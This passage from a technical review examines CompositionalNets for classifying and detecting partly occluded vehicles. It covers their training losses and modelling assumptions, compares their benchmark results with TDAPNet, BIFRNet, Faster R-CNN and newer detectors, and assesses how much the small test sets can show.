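Kortylewski and colleagues tested the maps on Occluded-Vehicles, where the exact outlines of the pasted occluders are known. They used different cut-offs on the score to label each pixel as occluded or not. At the cut-off where 20% of unoccluded pixels were wrongly marked as occluded, CompositionalNets outperformed the 2019 dictionary-based model by 12 points for white boxes, 19 for noise, 6 for textures and 8 for pasted objects. The earlier workshop paper had found that the dictionary-based model located occluders poorly unless they were plain white.

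The researchers tested each model only on pictures it had classified correctly, so these figures exclude the cases where the map is most likely to be wrong. Pasted objects were the hardest to locate, which Kortylewski and colleagues attribute to their fine, irregular outlines. The grid is also coarse, with neighbouring positions 16 pixels apart in the picture, so a thin pole can fall between them or affect several at once.

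A high score means that the features at that position resemble ordinary image patches more than anything the template contains there, which can happen even when nothing is in front of the vehicle. An unusual roof rack or a bright reflection could cause a high score. The background could too, because the templates cover the whole crop and include the vehicle's usual surroundings. For example, an aeroplane parked in front of a hangar might get high scores where the template has learned to match sky.

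Sun and colleagues point out that this kind of model can't outline an object because it doesn't separate the object from its background. The map is better understood as showing where the picture differs from the template, and an occluder is only one possible cause.

### How the network learns

Training starts from a backbone pretrained on ImageNet. The program runs the training pictures through it and groups the resulting feature vectors to get the initial kernels. It then groups the pictures of each class to get four initial templates for that class. It learns the occluder models from the separate collection of random photographs and keeps the occluder weights fixed from then on.

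The program next adjusts the other parameters to reduce a total loss, which measures how badly the network is doing. In the shorter 2020 paper, Kortylewski and colleagues define it as

*L* = *L*_class + 0.1 *L*_weight + 5 *L*_vmf + 1 *L*_mix

The classification loss *L*_class is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct class. To get the probabilities, the longer article doubles every class score before applying the standard formula, which makes the network more confident in its answer without changing the answer. For example, if the only classes are "bus", with a score of 1.9, and "bicycle", with a score of 1.0, doubling the scores raises the probability of "bus" from 71% to 86%.

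*L*_weight is the sum of the squares of the backbone's weights, and it discourages very large ones. Ordinary networks often use this term too. The other two terms are specific to CompositionalNets and train the kernels and templates to describe the features well, whether or not that helps to separate the classes.

The kernel loss finds the most similar kernel for each feature vector and rewards a closer match. Apart from a constant, it is

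*L*_vmf = −σ Σₚ max_k μ_k · *f*ₚ

The published conference version has a minimum here instead of the maximum. As written, that formula would adjust the kernel least similar to each feature vector, which contradicts the paper's explanation that the loss should make kernels similar to the features. The longer article has the maximum, which is correct if the constant in front of it is negative.

The template loss does the same for the mixing weights:

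*L*_mix = −Σₚ (1 − *z*ₚ) log *E*ₚ

Here *z*ₚ is 1 if the forward pass has treated position *p* as occluded and 0 otherwise, and *E*ₚ comes from the template that fitted the picture best. Training with this loss therefore improves one template at a time and skips any position that looks hidden. This formula includes the logarithm that is missing from the score, so if the score really is a raw sum, the network compares its templates by a different measure from the one used to learn them.

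Every forward pass of a CompositionalNet provides the best template and the positions that look occluded, so the network, unlike the 2019 model, doesn't need a separate step to assign pictures to templates.

Skipping positions that look hidden has a possible drawback. The training vehicles are unoccluded, so a position that looks hidden may show an unusual part of the vehicle, such as a ladder on the back of a bus. The template can't learn that part from the template loss as long as the occluder model explains it better. Kortylewski and colleagues did not test how often this happens.

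The two extra losses are needed because classification alone doesn't require accurate templates. Training might give a template very high values for a few details that distinguish buses from trains and neglect the rest of the bus. That could work well on fully visible vehicles. But *E*ₚ would no longer reliably measure how well a bus explains the features at *p*, so comparing it with *O*ₚ would not show what was hidden. In the longer article's tests, removing both losses hurt performance most on heavily occluded vehicles.

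The kernel loss may also help keep the occluder models valid. Their weights refer to particular kernels and stay fixed while the kernels continue to change. If a kernel that first represented a patch of plain wall gradually came to represent a bus window, the occluder models would start to treat bus windows as typical occluders. The loss ties the kernels to common patterns in the features, which should make such drift less likely but can't rule it out.

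In the longer article, Kortylewski and colleagues kept the backbone fixed and trained only the kernels and mixing weights, because training the backbone too had no significant effect on classification. They dropped *L*_weight and gave the other two extra losses a weight of 3 each. Sun and colleagues found a small but consistent gain from training everything together, but their task was to outline vehicles, including the hidden parts, which is harder than naming them.

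### What the model takes for granted

The product over positions assumes that once the template is known, the features at one position provide no further information about those at another. This is false, because neighbouring feature vectors depend on image patches that share about 84% of their width. If a bus window matches well at one position, it will probably match well at the next, and the model counts both as separate evidence. This exaggerates the differences between templates, but doesn't necessarily change which one scores highest.

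Occluders aren't independent from position to position either. A pedestrian covers a connected region, so a position surrounded by hidden ones is probably hidden too. Kortylewski and colleagues modelled occluders as "locally independent clutter" in 2019, and the 2020 model keeps this simplification, so its occlusion maps can look like scattered, isolated dots. For the pictures in the 2020 paper, the researchers smoothed the maps with a filter that replaces each value with the median of its neighbourhood, but they did not use the filter for classification.

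The model could reward connected regions, but the 196 labels could then no longer be chosen separately. The search would be slower and more complicated, and the gain in realism would have to justify that.

A CompositionalNet also relies on the vehicle being roughly centred and a standard size, because the mixing weights belong to fixed positions in the grid. Wang and colleagues explain that CompositionalNets learn from pictures cropped to the object's bounding box, the smallest rectangle that contains it. Each template therefore collects votes for an object in the centre of the picture. A slightly off-centre vehicle may still match well, since neighbouring feature vectors overlap and the training vehicles don't line up perfectly. A large shift, however, puts wheels where the template has windows or road.

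Occlusion can itself cause such a shift. Sun and colleagues note that the bounding box of a partly hidden object covers only the visible part. If a wall hides the front 40% of a car 200 pixels long, the centre of the box moves by 40 pixels, or two and a half grid positions. A lamp post across the middle of the car would leave the box unchanged. Sun and colleagues added a variable to their model for the distance between the centre of the box and the true centre of the object, but the 2020 classifier does not correct for this distance.

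This probably affects the two vehicle test sets differently. In Occluded-Vehicles, the experimenters paste occluders onto the pictures, which leaves the vehicle where the template needs it. The pictures in Occluded-COCO-Vehicles are crops based on bounding boxes, and some heavily occluded vehicles are likely to be misaligned. Misalignment may therefore make real occlusion harder for this model than artificial occlusion, regardless of what the occluders look like.

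Four templates are also few for all the ways a vehicle can appear. If they were spaced evenly around a car, each would have to cover views up to 45 degrees away from its central view. The mixing weights can allow for this by spreading the wheel over several neighbouring positions, but the template is then less useful for rejecting a wheel in the wrong place. The four templates in the 2020 model also have to cover differences in shape, such as those between a minibus and a double-decker. Sun and colleagues used eight templates for cars.

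Vehicles suit this approach because they are rigid. A car's wheels stay in the same place relative to its doors, whereas a dog's legs and head move in too many ways for a few fixed templates to describe. In the longer article, Kortylewski and colleagues acknowledge that their design is particularly suited to rigid objects and suggest finding better ways to model animals.

The occluder models also depend on the assumption that whatever hides the vehicle looks more like an ordinary image patch than like part of a vehicle. This is reasonable for trees, walls and pedestrians, but it fails when a car stands in front of a bus, because the car's wheels and windows match vehicle kernels strongly. The templates for "car" may fit those positions very well, and the comparison with *O*ₚ does not guard against a good match for the wrong object. Such cases are common in traffic, but Occluded-Vehicles contains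 none because its creators avoided using vehicles as occluders.

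## How much does it help on vehicles, and which part of the design does the work?

When the training pictures show only unoccluded vehicles, CompositionalNets recognise partly hidden ones much better than ordinary networks. On Occluded-Vehicles, the best version built on VGG-16 averaged 95.4% over the thirteen conditions, against 83.6% for VGG-16 alone. With pasted objects hiding 60–80% of the vehicle (L3), the scores were 88.4% and 62.2%. But the advantage nearly disappears against a newer network trained on pictures with pasted occluders.

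### Results with artificial occluders

Kortylewski and colleagues built CompositionalNets on three backbones, VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt. The ResNet-50 and ResNeXt versions use features from the last block of layers. The scores for the version that combines features from VGG-16's fourth and fifth pooling layers come from their shorter 2020 paper, and the other scores come from their longer article.

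| Network | L0 | White boxes, L3 | Objects, L3 | Average of 13 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.2% | 67.9% | 62.2% | 83.6% |
| CompositionalNet, VGG-16 fourth step | 97.4% | 86.3% | 88.1% | 92.2% |
| CompositionalNet, VGG-16 fifth step | 99.3% | 90.1% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| CompositionalNet, VGG-16 both steps | 99.3% | 91.7% | 88.4% | 95.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 99.1% | 66.1% | 58.3% | 84.1% |
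| CompositionalNet, ResNet-50 | 99.3% | 86.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| ResNeXt | 99.7% | 68.0% | 55.9% | 83.4% |
| CompositionalNet, ResNeXt | 99.7% | 90.3% | 83.3% | 94.1% |

The compositional head raised the average by about 8 to 12 points, whichever backbone it used. With about 4,500 test vehicles, the sampling error in any one condition is less than a point. Retraining can change a score by much more than that, as the three VGG-16 baselines showed, but a lucky training run is unlikely to explain gains on all three backbones.

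The 2019 compositional model recognised only 92.1% of fully visible vehicles and relied on VGG-16 for the easy pictures. The two-layer CompositionalNet scored 99.3% on fully visible vehicles without such help. With pasted objects at L3, it was barely ahead of the 2019 combined system, which scored 87.2%. Most of the improvement since 2019 was on vehicles covered by boxes. With white boxes at L3, for example, accuracy rose from 71.6% to 91.7%. People scored 98.3% at L3, about ten points higher than the two-layer network scored with pasted objects.

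Features from the fourth pooling step worked much better for pasted objects at L3, while those from the fifth worked better for boxes and for fully visible vehicles. A feature vector after the fifth step depends on a patch more than 200 pixels wide, which is almost the whole picture. It can describe large structures, but at L3 it nearly always includes part of the occluder. Patches for the fourth step are about half as wide, so more of them should fit into the gaps that irregular objects leave. Combining the two steps kept the strengths of both.

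### TDAPNet, which turns down occluded features

TDAPNet has no model of what an occluder looks like and relies on partial matching, which gives unfamiliar features less weight. To get the weights, it compares the feature vector at each position with a dictionary of 512 typical patterns *d*_k and keeps the strongest response, *a*ₚ = max_k *f*ₚ · *d*_k. It leaves *f*ₚ at its original length here, because a trained network tends to respond weakly to irrelevant background. The weight is then

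*A*ₚ = min{ max(*a*ₚ, *a*_low), *a*_high } / *a*_high

The two limits depend on the picture. The fifth of positions with the strongest responses get a weight of 1, and the fifth with the weakest all share one low weight above zero. The lower limit ensures that parts of the vehicle still count when they look wrong only because an occluder next to them has disturbed their features.

The network enlarges this grid of weights, multiplies the output of VGG-16's first pooling step by it and runs the later layers again. With three of these feedback passes, TDAPNet averaged 92.8% on Occluded-Vehicles, compared with 92.1% for partial matching without feedback. The gain was largest for pasted objects at L3, where accuracy rose from 74.5% to 79.8%. Xiao and colleagues measured how much an occluder changed the features after the fourth pooling step. Four passes reduced the change by only 10–22%, depending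 on the occluder, which may be why feedback added so little to the average.

Using several prototypes per class also helped a little. With three passes, TDAPNet averaged 91.2% with one prototype per class, 92.8% with four and 92.9% with eight. Partial matching added 8.6 points, so discounting the occluder mattered far more than using separate templates for different viewpoints.

TDAPNet's average accuracy is almost the same as that of the CompositionalNet built on VGG-16's fifth pooling step, the same step at which TDAPNet compares pictures with its prototypes. With pasted objects at L3, TDAPNet is seven points ahead. An explicit occluder model is evidently not the only way to get this kind of robustness. When Xiao and colleagues moved the prototypes to the fourth step, accuracy fell in most conditions but rose for pasted objects at L3, the same trade-off as in CompositionalNets. The two-layer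 CompositionalNet's lead over TDAPNet may therefore come as much from using both steps as from how it handles occluders.

### Results with real occluders

On Occluded-COCO-Vehicles, the comparison depends heavily on the training pictures. The table gives the average over L0 to L3 for networks trained on unoccluded PASCAL3D+ vehicles, networks fine-tuned on unoccluded COCO vehicles, and networks fine-tuned on COCO vehicles with CutPaste, which pastes artificial occluders onto the training pictures.

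| Network | PASCAL3D+ | COCO | COCO with CutPaste |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 81.0% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| TDAPNet | 86.4% | 86.5% | 89.3% |
| CompositionalNet, VGG-16 fifth step | 87.5% | 90.3% | 93.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 86.1% | 86.6% | 92.8% |
| CompositionalNet, ResNet-50 | 90.9% | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| ResNeXt | 87.7% | 88.5% | 94.1% |
| CompositionalNet, ResNeXt | 93.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |

Kortylewski and colleagues point out that plain ResNeXt beat TDAPNet, a network designed for occlusion. But TDAPNet is built on VGG-16, which it beat by 5.4 points when both were trained on PASCAL3D+. The result from training with CutPaste counts more against TDAPNet, because there it did slightly worse than VGG-16. Its method of discounting occluders seems to have been no better than what an ordinary network learned from that training.

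CompositionalNets stayed ahead with all three backbones when the training images included occluders added by CutPaste, but their lead fell from 7.9 points to 2.9 for VGG-16, from 7.2 to 1.4 for ResNet-50 and from 6.3 to 0.9 for ResNeXt. With this training, the compositional head added less to stronger backbones.

The ResNeXt CompositionalNet trained only on PASCAL3D+ scored 93.5%, close to the 94.1% for a standard ResNeXt trained with COCO pictures and CutPaste. The CompositionalNet's fine-tuning included no photographs from the test's source and no pasted occluders. Kortylewski and colleagues present this result as evidence that CompositionalNets need less data, and it is probably the best argument for them. But anyone who can collect suitable photographs and paste occluders onto them could get about the same accuracy from a standard network, which is also two to three times as fast.

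### How much can 73 photographs show?

L3 contains only 73 real photographs but makes up a quarter of each average. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays from the true accuracy because of the choice of test pictures, is

SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

For an accuracy *p* of 80% on *n* = 73 pictures, the standard error is 4.7 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends about 9 points on either side.

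The main result does not depend on L3. With both networks trained only on PASCAL3D+, ResNeXt misclassified about 132 of the 1,147 occluded photographs and its CompositionalNet misclassified about 75. Of the roughly 57 extra correct answers, 48 came from L1 and L2. A gap this large would be very unlikely if the two networks had the same true accuracy.

The CompositionalNet's lead over an augmented network is too small to rule out chance. At L3, the ResNeXt CompositionalNet trained on unoccluded COCO vehicles scored 91.8% and ResNeXt with CutPaste scored 89.0%, or 67 correct answers against 65. Both networks classified the same photographs, which can make a comparison more precise than the standard errors suggest, but not enough to make a difference of two conclusive. Even if the networks had disagreed on only two photographs, two equally accurate networks would produce a result this lopsided,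 with one of them right on both, half the time.

Kortylewski and colleagues also combined CutPaste with AutoAugment, a preset mix of changes to a picture's colours and geometry. Trained with both, ResNeXt gave 66 correct answers at L3 and averaged 94.6%, compared with 94.8% for the CompositionalNet. They describe the CompositionalNet as slightly better, but each average has a sampling error of about 0.9 points, most of it from L3.

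The ranking also depends on how the average weights the occlusion levels. Across all 3,183 photographs, ResNeXt with CutPaste classified about seven more correctly than the CompositionalNet without augmentation. It got about 12 more of the unoccluded vehicles right and about five fewer of the occluded ones. These differences matter little in practice, so the two approaches are best regarded as equal on this test.

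### A later network that fills in the hidden features

In *BIFRNet*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2023) tried to restore the features that the occluder had hidden. Their network, also built on VGG-16, has a side branch that estimates which positions are visible. Another module then fills in features for the hidden positions, using the visible features and a stored pattern for each class. During training, this module learns to reproduce the features that VGG-16 extracts from the same picture without the occluder.

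BIFRNet scored 95.8% with pasted objects at L3, 7.4 points above the two-layer CompositionalNet and close to the human score. But BIFRNet had trained on pictures with white boxes, noise and pasted image patches, and on masks showing where the occluders were, while the CompositionalNet had trained only on unoccluded vehicles. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the design with that of the training pictures. It also lacks the obvious control, an ordinary VGG-16 trained on the same occluded pictures.

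When Zhang and colleagues removed the module that fills in features and retrained the network, it still scored 92.8% with pasted objects at L3. The module therefore added three points, and the rest of the lead must have come from other parts of the design or from the training.

BIFRNet lost most of its lead on photographs with real occluders. It and the two-layer CompositionalNet each recognised 63 of the 73 vehicles at L3. BIFRNet did better at L2 (93.5% against 90.9%) and slightly worse at L1 (94.8% against 95.3%). Its overall average was 93.5%, the same as that of the single-layer VGG-16 CompositionalNet with CutPaste. A large gain with artificial occluders can evidently be a poor predictor of the gain with real ones, particularly when the network was trained on similar artificial occluders.

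### Removing parts of the training

To find out why the compositional head helps, Kortylewski and colleagues trained the ResNeXt version only on unoccluded pictures, with and without its two extra losses. The kernel loss keeps the vMF kernels close to the backbone's features, and the template loss makes each template describe the whole object.

| Version | L0 | White boxes, L3 | Objects, L3 | Average of 13 conditions |
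|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNeXt | 99.7% | 68.0% | 55.9% | 83.4% |
| Compositional head before training | 98.1% | 75.7% | 67.9% | 87.0% |
| Classification loss only | 99.5% | 71.0% | 58.3% | 84.4% |
| With template loss | 99.6% | 87.0% | 77.6% | 90.1% |
| With kernel loss | 99.9% | 87.8% | 83.9% | 93.0% |
| With both losses | 99.7% | 90.3% | 83.3% | 94.1% |

Before any training, the head beat ordinary ResNeXt by 3.6 points, using only the kernels and templates it got from grouping features and pictures. Training it with the classification loss alone made it better on fully visible vehicles but worse at L3, and it lost most of its advantage over ResNeXt. The network still had its templates and occluder models, so these parts help only if training keeps the templates accurate as descriptions of the object.

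Leaving the pretrained features alone does not by itself explain the robustness. Kortylewski and colleagues kept the backbone fixed while training the head, but the version with only the classification loss had the same fixed backbone and still did badly.

The kernel loss helped more than the template loss. Alone, it raised average accuracy by 8.6 points, and adding the template loss raised it by another 1.1. One plausible reason is that the fixed occluder models depend on the kernels, and the kernel loss limits how far the kernels drift. The template loss alone greatly improved accuracy at L3 but lowered it at L1 for all four types of occluder. Kortylewski and colleagues nevertheless write that it improved performance in all experiments.

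These results show that the extra losses are necessary, but not how much the occluder models contribute. Measuring that would require testing a version with both losses and no occluder models. The occluder model was the most valuable component of the 2019 system, but the 2020 head may depend less on occluder models if it adds raw likelihoods instead of multiplying them.

### Ignoring the occluder or locating it

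Occluder localisation and classification can improve one without the other, as Kortylewski and colleagues found when they compared more backbones in their longer 2020 article. Their 2019 workshop paper, which replaced the ones and zeros with a distribution over the original features, had reported improvements in both.

The CompositionalNets built on the last layers of the three backbones located pasted objects about equally well, but at L3 the ResNeXt version recognised 83.3% of the vehicles behind these objects, while the other two recognised about 73%. With white boxes, the ResNeXt version located the occluders less well than the VGG-16 version but classified the vehicles just as well.

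Kortylewski and colleagues suggest that a network can become robust to occlusion in two ways. Its backbone may learn features that hardly change when something covers part of the object, much as features can become insensitive to lighting, or its head can detect which positions are occluded and discount them. These two mechanisms can conflict. If a pole in front of a bus window barely alters the features there, the bus template still fits well, which helps classification. But the occluder model then fits no better than the bus template at that position, so the occlusion map misses the pole.

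On this account, ResNeXt relies more on its features and VGG-16 more on locating the occluder. Two findings fit this explanation. CompositionalNets built on VGG-16 located occluders better than those built on ResNet-50 or ResNeXt layers of similar resolution. Earlier layers, whose features are usually more sensitive to such changes, also gave better occlusion maps than later layers of the same backbone.

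The account is also meant to explain why the ResNet-50 and ResNeXt versions did better with real occluders than with pasted objects. Pretraining on ImageNet could have made their features insensitive to real occluders in particular. The scores only partly support this. A CompositionalNet built on ResNeXt's second-last block did worse with real occluders at every level. The version built on VGG-16's fifth step did better with real occluders at L3, though by only about four photographs.

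Kortylewski and colleagues call the explanation a conjecture, and it is hard to confirm from the localisation test because each network was tested only on pictures it had classified correctly, so the networks were judged on different sets of pictures. Measuring how much an occluder changes each backbone's features, as Xiao and colleagues did for VGG-16, would test the idea more directly.

### Can people see how it reached its answer?

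Kortylewski and colleagues describe CompositionalNets as highly interpretable: a person can understand how they reach an answer. They cite the occlusion maps as part of their evidence. If the conjecture about features is right, the backbones that classify most accurately will tend to produce less accurate maps, so a user may have to choose between accurate classification and accurate maps.

Another test used network dissection to check whether the vMF kernels act as part detectors. This method finds the image regions where a kernel responds most strongly and measures their overlap with parts that people have outlined, such as wheels and doors. Compared with the backbone's own features, the kernels matched more vehicle parts and fewer unrelated ones, such as pots and caps. This is reasonable evidence that many kernels respond to recognisable parts, even though the model was trained without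 part labels.

After training, far fewer kernels matched each part. For the part with the most matches, the number fell from 26–42, depending on the backbone, to 8–10. Kortylewski and colleagues interpret this as less duplication, with the kernels covering a more varied set of parts, but training may also have made many kernels harder to name. The trained networks matched 8–15 kinds of part, which implies at most about 120 matching kernels, or less than a quarter if the network has 512. The outlines are coarse and use one "windowpane" label for cars, aeroplanes and houses, so the method could easily miss a kernel for something as specific as a bus windscreen.

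Each class has four mixture components, or templates, and each template mostly covered a limited range of the viewpoints recorded for the training vehicles. The winning template therefore gives a rough idea of which way the vehicle is facing. This is partly to be expected, because the program sorts the pictures by their arrangement of parts before training starts. The analysis used unoccluded training pictures, so it doesn't show how often the network picks the right template for a half-hidden vehicle.

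Even models designed to estimate orientation are less accurate under heavy occlusion. *Emergence of a Shared Canonical Object Frame from In-the-Wild Videos* (2026) tested several on PASCAL3D+ objects at the same four occlusion levels. Its own model was within 30 degrees of the true orientation for 79.8% of unoccluded objects, 75.4% at L2 and 63.0% at L3. OriAny.V2, which had trained on some of the same pictures, fell only from 76.5% to 70.6% at L3. A CompositionalNet might name a vehicle correctly while using a template for the wrong viewpoint, and its occlusion map would then be based on parts in the wrong places.

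A CompositionalNet offers more to inspect than an ordinary head, since it provides a template, a set of kernel responses and an occlusion map for every answer. None of the three analyses addressed whether these help people notice a wrong answer. A test could show people the maps for correct and incorrect answers and ask them to identify the incorrect ones.

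## Can it find a partly hidden vehicle in a whole scene?

In the vehicle tests so far, a classifier received a picture already cropped to one vehicle. A detector receives the whole scene and has to find the vehicle, name it and draw a bounding box around it, ideally including the hidden part. Checking every possible box is impractical because even a 224-by-224-pixel picture contains about 635 million.

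Researchers usually score a predicted box *A* against the correct box *B* by their intersection over union (IoU), the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

In the 2020 tests, a box counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU above 0.5. If a wall hides one end of a car, covering 40% of its length, a box around the visible part has an IoU of 0.6 with a box around the whole car, and passes. If the wall hides 60%, the IoU is 0.4, and the box fails even if the detector has recognised the car.

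### How Faster R-CNN proposes boxes

Ren, He and colleagues (2015), in *Faster R-CNN*, used a small network to suggest boxes worth examining. This region proposal network slides over the backbone's feature map. At each position it considers nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. For every anchor it estimates whether an object of any kind is there, and how to move and resize the anchor to fit. Horizontally, the adjustments are

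*t*_x = (*x* − *x*_a) / *w*_a and *t*_w = log(*w* / *w*_a)

where *x* and *w* are the centre and width of the new box, and *x*_a and *w*_a those of the anchor. A typical map has about 2,400 positions and so about 21,600 anchors. A few hundred of the best proposals go to a second stage, which classifies their contents and refines the boxes.

The proposal network learns to reproduce the boxes in its training data. Zhan, Xie and Zisserman (2022), in *A Tri-Layer Plugin to Improve Occluded Detection*, point out that almost all large detection datasets label only the visible part of each object. Training on unoccluded vehicles doesn't teach the network to extend a box behind an occluder either, because the whole vehicle is visible.

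Kortylewski and colleagues report that the proposals mostly cover the visible part of the vehicle and are often off-centre. A CompositionalNet's templates are built for parts in fixed places, so even a box that passes the IoU test can misalign them.

### Voting for the centre and two corners

In their 2020 detection paper, Wang and colleagues replaced region proposals with a search by the compositional model. The program places each template at every position in the feature map and calculates how well it fits, which produces a map of votes for the object's centre. It keeps the peaks above a threshold and discards weaker peaks that overlap with them.

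The centre alone doesn't determine the size of the box, so the researchers also learned templates for the features around two opposite corners. If a hedge hides the front of a bus, the model can still estimate the position of a front corner from the visible windows and rear wheel, using their usual distance from it. The highest peaks in the two corner maps define the box.

During training, the program scales the votes in each map so that they add up to 1. The published loss for each map then simplifies to

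*L* = 1 − *v*

where *v* is the share of the votes at the correct position. If 70% of the votes for a corner are in the right place, the loss is 0.3.

The test vehicles were all about 224 pixels in size, so the results don't show how well this method would find a distant car and a nearby bus in the same scene. Faster R-CNN's anchors of different sizes are meant to handle such scenes.

### How much should the surroundings count?

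Aeroplanes often appear against the sky, so sky is some evidence for an aeroplane. When the aeroplane is fully visible, the sky adds to evidence that is already strong. But to find an object that is mostly hidden, a detector has to accept much lower scores, and an empty background alone may then score high enough to count as a detection. Wang and colleagues give the example of a detector that reports an aeroplane in the sky when it should find a heavily occluded car. Classifiers make similar mistakes about context, but a detector can make them at many more places in an image.

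To control this effect, the researchers separated objects from their surroundings in the training pictures. They grouped features from outside the bounding boxes into typical background patterns, then marked similar features inside the boxes as background too. The model learns separate mixing weights for object and context and combines them as

*E*ₚ = ω p(*f*ₚ | context) + (1 − ω) p(*f*ₚ | object)

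The weight ω is set by hand. At 0.5, object and context count equally, as in the original CompositionalNet. At 0, context has no effect. The following values are invented.

| What the position shows | Object likelihood | Context likelihood | *E*ₚ, ω = 0.5 | *E*ₚ, ω = 0.2 | *E*ₚ, ω = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.425 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Sky beside the aeroplane | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.475 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

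At ω = 0.5, a patch of sky in the right place counts slightly more than a wing. A building in front of an aeroplane probably also covers some of the sky around the aeroplane, so a location with only sky could get a higher total than the aeroplane's location. At ω = 0.2, the wing counts about three times as much as the sky.

### Results on real photographs

Wang and colleagues trained the detectors on PASCAL3D+ vehicles and tested them on COCO photographs with real occluders. The table's figures come from Kortylewski and colleagues' longer article. All the CompositionalNets here use VGG-16 and were trained only on unoccluded vehicles.

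| Detector | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, no augmentation | 77.2% | 59.0% | 40.8% | 24.6% | 50.4% |
| Faster R-CNN, CutOut | 80.7% | 63.3% | 45.0% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| Faster R-CNN, pasted occluders | 82.5% | 66.0% | 50.7% | 45.6% | 61.2% |
| CompositionalNet, region proposals, ω = 0 | 60.0% | 49.7% | 45.4% | 38.6% | 48.4% |
| CompositionalNet, voting, ω = 0.5 | 81.6% | 70.8% | 51.7% | 40.4% | 61.1% |
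| CompositionalNet, voting, ω = 0.2 | 86.8% | 77.8% | 65.4% | 59.6% | 72.4% |
| CompositionalNet, voting, ω = 0 | 89.4% | 76.2% | 61.1% | 54.4% | 70.3% |

Both papers call these scores average precision, which normally takes into account all the boxes a detector proposes. But the researchers scored only the most confident box in each picture, so the figures are closer to the share of pictures in which that box was right. A false aeroplane in the sky lowers the score only if the detector is more confident in it than in the correct box. L0 seems to include some lightly occluded vehicles, because its scores match a weighted average of two levels that Wang and colleagues had reported separately.

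With ω at 0.2, the CompositionalNet beat ordinary Faster R-CNN by 35 points at L3. All the L3 scores match whole numbers of correct answers out of 57, so this level probably contained only 57 photographs. If so, the CompositionalNet got 34 right, ordinary Faster R-CNN 14, and Faster R-CNN trained with pasted occluders 26. A lead of eight photographs over the occluder-trained detector would be weak evidence alone, but the CompositionalNet also led that detector by 12 points at L1 and 15 at L2, which together contain over 700 photographs.

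This whole lead comes from the context weight. At ω = 0.5, the CompositionalNet had almost the same average as the augmented Faster R-CNN and did worse at L3. The comparison doesn't include a CompositionalNet trained with pasted occluders, so it can't show whether the two remedies would work better together.

Ignoring context worked best on whole vehicles (L0). On occluded vehicles, a small context weight did better than none, by 1.6 points at L1, 4.3 at L2 and 5.2 at L3, though the L3 difference amounts to three photographs. In a separate test with pasted occluders, the averages for ω = 0.2 and ω = 0 were practically the same. The evidence that ω = 0.5 is too high is much stronger than the evidence for any particular lower value.

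It is also unclear which boxes counted as correct. COCO's labels cover only the visible part of each vehicle, and Wang and colleagues don't mention redrawing them. If they used the original labels, a box that correctly included a car's hidden front could count as an error. The pasted-occluder test avoids this problem because the full outline of each vehicle is known.

### Is the proposal or the classifier at fault?

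The CompositionalNet with ordinary region proposals averaged 48.4%, against 70.3% for the voting version at the same ω, so this model depends heavily on alignment. Wang and colleagues also conclude that proposal networks become less accurate as occluders cover more of the background, but their results with pasted occluders offer little support for this.

In those results, region proposals lowered the CompositionalNet's score by 20–24 points at every level of occlusion. The score fell from 94.0% to 73.1% even on fully visible vehicles, which have no hidden parts for a proposal to leave out. The proposals may have been too rough for the templates. Faster R-CNN normally refines each box in its second stage, and the researchers may have lost some of that refinement when they replaced its classifier.

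The most heavily occluded vehicles are a better test. With 60–80% of the vehicle hidden, Faster R-CNN's score fell from 46.3% to 27.0% as the occluders covered more of the background. The score of a system combining region proposals with a compositional classifier fell only from 47.9% to 46.5%. If the proposals had become much worse, both scores should have fallen sharply, so Faster R-CNN's ordinary classifier is the likelier cause of its drop. This agrees with *DeepVoting*'s earlier finding about vehicle parts.

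The only independent test of this detector in this report gave a very different result. In *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context* (2025), the context-aware CompositionalNet had a precision of 9.8% on ten occluded grocery products, against 51.1% for YOLOv3, a standard detector from 2018. The researchers suggest the CompositionalNet couldn't handle crowded scenes. But a score this close to one in ten could also indicate a problem with the set-up, so the result is weak evidence about vehicles.

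### Newer detectors

Newer detectors don't necessarily handle occlusion better than Faster R-CNN, although it was already five years old in 2020 and its VGG-16 backbone was older still. *PMMA* (2026) compared seven detectors on people using mobility aids. DINO, a more recent transformer-based detector, was the best when nothing was hidden but did poorly under occlusion, where Faster R-CNN was still among the best.

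Zhan and colleagues tested stronger detectors with Swin backbones, a type of vision transformer, on everyday objects in COCO. The detectors found 59–63% of partly occluded objects, but only 32–36% of those that an occluder had split into separate pieces. An object counted as found only if the detector's outline closely matched its own, so the detectors probably located some of the missed objects but outlined them badly.

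Current detectors appear to have no published results on the 2020 vehicle tests. The most detailed recent figures for occluded vehicles come from *ALIGN* (Baek, Jang and colleagues, 2025), which tested CMT-Large on nuScenes, a large collection of driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. CMT-Large is a 2023 detector that combines cameras with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance.

| Share of the vehicle visible | Cars | Buses | Trucks | Motorcycles |
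|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 93.5% | 81.4% | 67.1% | 87.5% |
| 60–80% | 79.3% | 65.5% | 40.4% | 73.5% |
| 40–60% | 64.8% | 43.3% | 15.8% | 48.1% |
| 0–40% | 49.7% | 15.5% | 8.4% | 41.7% |

These scores are not comparable with those from 2020 because nuScenes uses a different measure. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) explains that nuScenes accepts a detection if its centre is within a set distance of the true centre on the ground, and averages the results for distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. The size of the drop is also uncertain. The scores at the four levels seem too low to fit the overall scores, perhaps because correct detections of vehicles from other levels counted as false alarms. Heavily hidden vehicles may also be further away, which could explain part of the drop. Still, a drop from 81.4% to 15.5% for buses suggests that newer detectors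 have not solved the problem.

Baek and colleagues' own method also estimates the centre of a partly hidden object. It uses lidar to find a point on the visible surface, then moves further along the line of sight by a distance typical of that kind of object. The detector starts its search near that second point. For vehicles less than 40% visible, this raised CMT-Large's score by only 1.4 points for cars and 2.8 for buses.

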